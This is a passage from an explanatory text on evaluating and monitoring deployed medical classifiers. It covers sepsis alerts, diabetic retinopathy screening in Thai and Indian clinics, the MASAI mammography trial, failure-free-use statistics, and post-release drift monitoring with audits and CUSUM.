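| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A warning system could behave very differently at a hospital that copied another's threshold. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

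Epic considers scores from the first hour unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. This left 70% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The threshold catches 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there, and the AUROC doesn't account for the excluded cases.

The old version ran silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients. Its AUROC was lower at every site, ranging from 65% to 84%. The new version is probably better, but the comparison favours it in two ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues used to judge both versions. Staff also saw only the new version's alerts, which could affect the labels.

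Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch. That is only partly reassuring, because the old version also sent alerts and could have inflated the earlier rates.

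Alerts can also make a model look worse than it is. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the alert counts as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions". Observation alone can't separate the effects of these treatments from the model's accuracy.

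#### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, they watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The visits continued for eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

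The system rejects photographs that it classifies as too poor to assess. Nurses had dozens of patients an hour and often took the photographs in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a report in MIT Technology Review. Clinics told patients whose photographs were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

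Most of the earlier kinds of test could have revealed at most part of this problem. Developers could have darkened and blurred test photographs and counted the rejections, but they would still have needed to know how dark the clinics were. A second dataset would have shown the rejection rate if it included every photograph the nurses took, but many datasets contain only usable ones. The quality check is a kind of detector of unfamiliar inputs, and it may have worked as intended, but a rejection could mean a journey to a specialist for the patient. No proof about the classifier could have covered the lighting or that journey.

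The classifier was accurate when it did give an answer, so a study of accuracy alone would have missed most of what frustrated the nurses. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), while the specialists who checked the images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease.

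In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked 4,537 photographs from 45 sites that used the same system. The system had rejected 20.9% of all the photographs and 32.5% of the photographs from patients over 60. Specialists considered only 13.1% of all the photographs unusable, so they could assess at least 351 of the 947 that the system rejected. The developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the system's answers on the photographs it accepted.

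Results for this system don't apply to others that do the same job. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study of several competing systems, found sensitivities from 60% to 98%. The share of healthy patients the systems cleared ranged from 14% to 96%.

### A randomized trial of mammography

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a procedure that uses the classifier or one that doesn't. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, researchers can attribute a difference in results to the procedure if chance is unlikely to explain it.

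*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

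| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers and colleagues chose this outcome because interval cancers include those that the readers missed. They decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support narrowly met the criterion, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI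 support in breast cancer screening* reports that it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The higher share of cancers found at screening needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers.

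The trial compared two ways of organizing screening, so it can't separate the software's contribution from the radiologists'. It doesn't show whether the scores or the marks helped more, or how many cancers the software would miss alone. The trial's main question was whether more cancers would be missed if most images were read by only one radiologist. No test of the software alone could have answered that, because the answer depends on how radiologists read an image after seeing its score. Working with AI may also change their skills. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before they became used to AI support and 22.4% afterwards. That design can't rule out other causes for the drop.

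England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and run at 30 sites (The Citizen, same title, 2026). More sites should help show whether the Swedish result holds elsewhere.

### How many uses without a failure?

A hospital or airport may instead want to set a target, such as a failure rate below 0.1%, and use the system until there is enough evidence that the system meets it. The 3/N rule implies that supporting a target p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent uses without a failure, or more exactly ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The last column shows how long this takes for a fog classifier that gives one answer an hour.

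| Target failure rate | Failure-free uses needed | Time at one use an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 342 years |

A single failure raises the number of uses needed for the 0.1% target from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 uses without a failure.

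The count supports a claim only about the conditions during the test. Suppose the airport tests from May to early September, and the classifier fails in 0.01% of those hours but in 1% of winter hours. The classifier has a 74% chance of passing the test, but would then fail in about 22 hours of a 90-day winter. To support the target for winter alone, the airport would need 2,995 winter hours, more than one such winter contains.

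Moving the classifier to another airport raises the same problem. If no kind of weather is more than five times as common at the new airport as at the old one, and the classifier's failure rate in each kind of weather is the same at both, then its overall failure rate at the new airport is at most five times as high. An upper limit of 0.1% supported by the original test becomes 0.5%. If the new airport has weather that never occurred during the test, the original failure count gives no limit.

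The uses must also be independent. A hundred school cameras that each send one image a second produce three million images in a little over eight hours. But the images mostly show the same corridors and students, so they amount to far fewer than three million independent tests. Hourly weather has the same problem on a smaller scale, because one fog bank can last all morning.

Rare but important cases should be counted separately. In the Indian study, 146 of the photographs showed severe disease, and the system referred all of those patients to a specialist. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe disease since 2019. If the miss rate were 2%, it would also have missed about 450. Their sample included only photographs on which three specialists had agreed,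 so the miss rate for difficult cases is less certain. With about three severe cases per site on average, the study can't show whether any one clinic has a problem.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a classifier is difficult when the correct label arrives late or not at all. An airport can check a fog warning within the hour, but MASAI's researchers needed two years of follow-up to learn which cancers screening had missed. Often the label never arrives for one kind of answer. A clinic that sends suspected cases to a specialist learns which alarms were false, but may never hear about a patient it wrongly cleared.

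A random audit can fill this gap. Brant and colleagues describe one in India in which specialists checked about 400 images every quarter, drawn from all users of the system. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the "normal" ones. Such audits have to be large. If one in 1,000 of these X-rays actually shows disease, a check of 500 will find no error 61% of the time. The Indian sample contained only about eight severe cases per quarter, and finding no misses among eight cases would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. An audit of that size could reveal a collapse in accuracy within a quarter, but not a gradual decline.

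#### Signals that need no labels

Between audits, engineers can track things that need no labels:

- **Inputs:** the average and spread of each reading, the share of missing values and the type of scanner.
- **Outputs:** the number of alerts, the distribution of scores and the share of rejected inputs.
- **Users:** how often staff override an answer and how long they take to respond.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends several of these, and *TRIAGE* advises checking them separately for different patient groups, because a stable average can hide a change in one group.

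Small changes are hard to tell from chance in any one week, so some monitoring systems add them up. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, among the methods that researchers have tried on medical AI. If xₜ is this week's value, μ the usual value and k a small allowance for chance, the running total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

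Suppose an eye clinic takes 200 photographs a week, and the system usually rejects 21% of them. The rate reaches 26% by chance two or three times a year. But if a dirty lens keeps it at 26%, a running total of each week's excess over 21%, minus an allowance of 2 points a week, grows by 3 points a week. With the alarm set at 10 points, the clinic gets a warning in the fourth week.

These signals can show that something has changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen. A new scanner may alter every image without causing any errors. More alerts may mean that more people are ill, as in the pneumonia example of Lipton and co-authors, or that the classifier has started to make mistakes. After a concept shift, such as a new definition of poor visibility, many answers become wrong while the readings and outputs look the same as before, so only new labels can reveal the errors.

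Monitoring also has to start again when the developer changes the classifier. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the mammography software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. In a programme organized like MASAI, the new version would send more of these screen-detected cancers to a second radiologist. MASAI's results come from the old version, so they don't reflect this apparent improvement.

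There is little evidence on how well hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for doing so, but few studies of how organizations do it.
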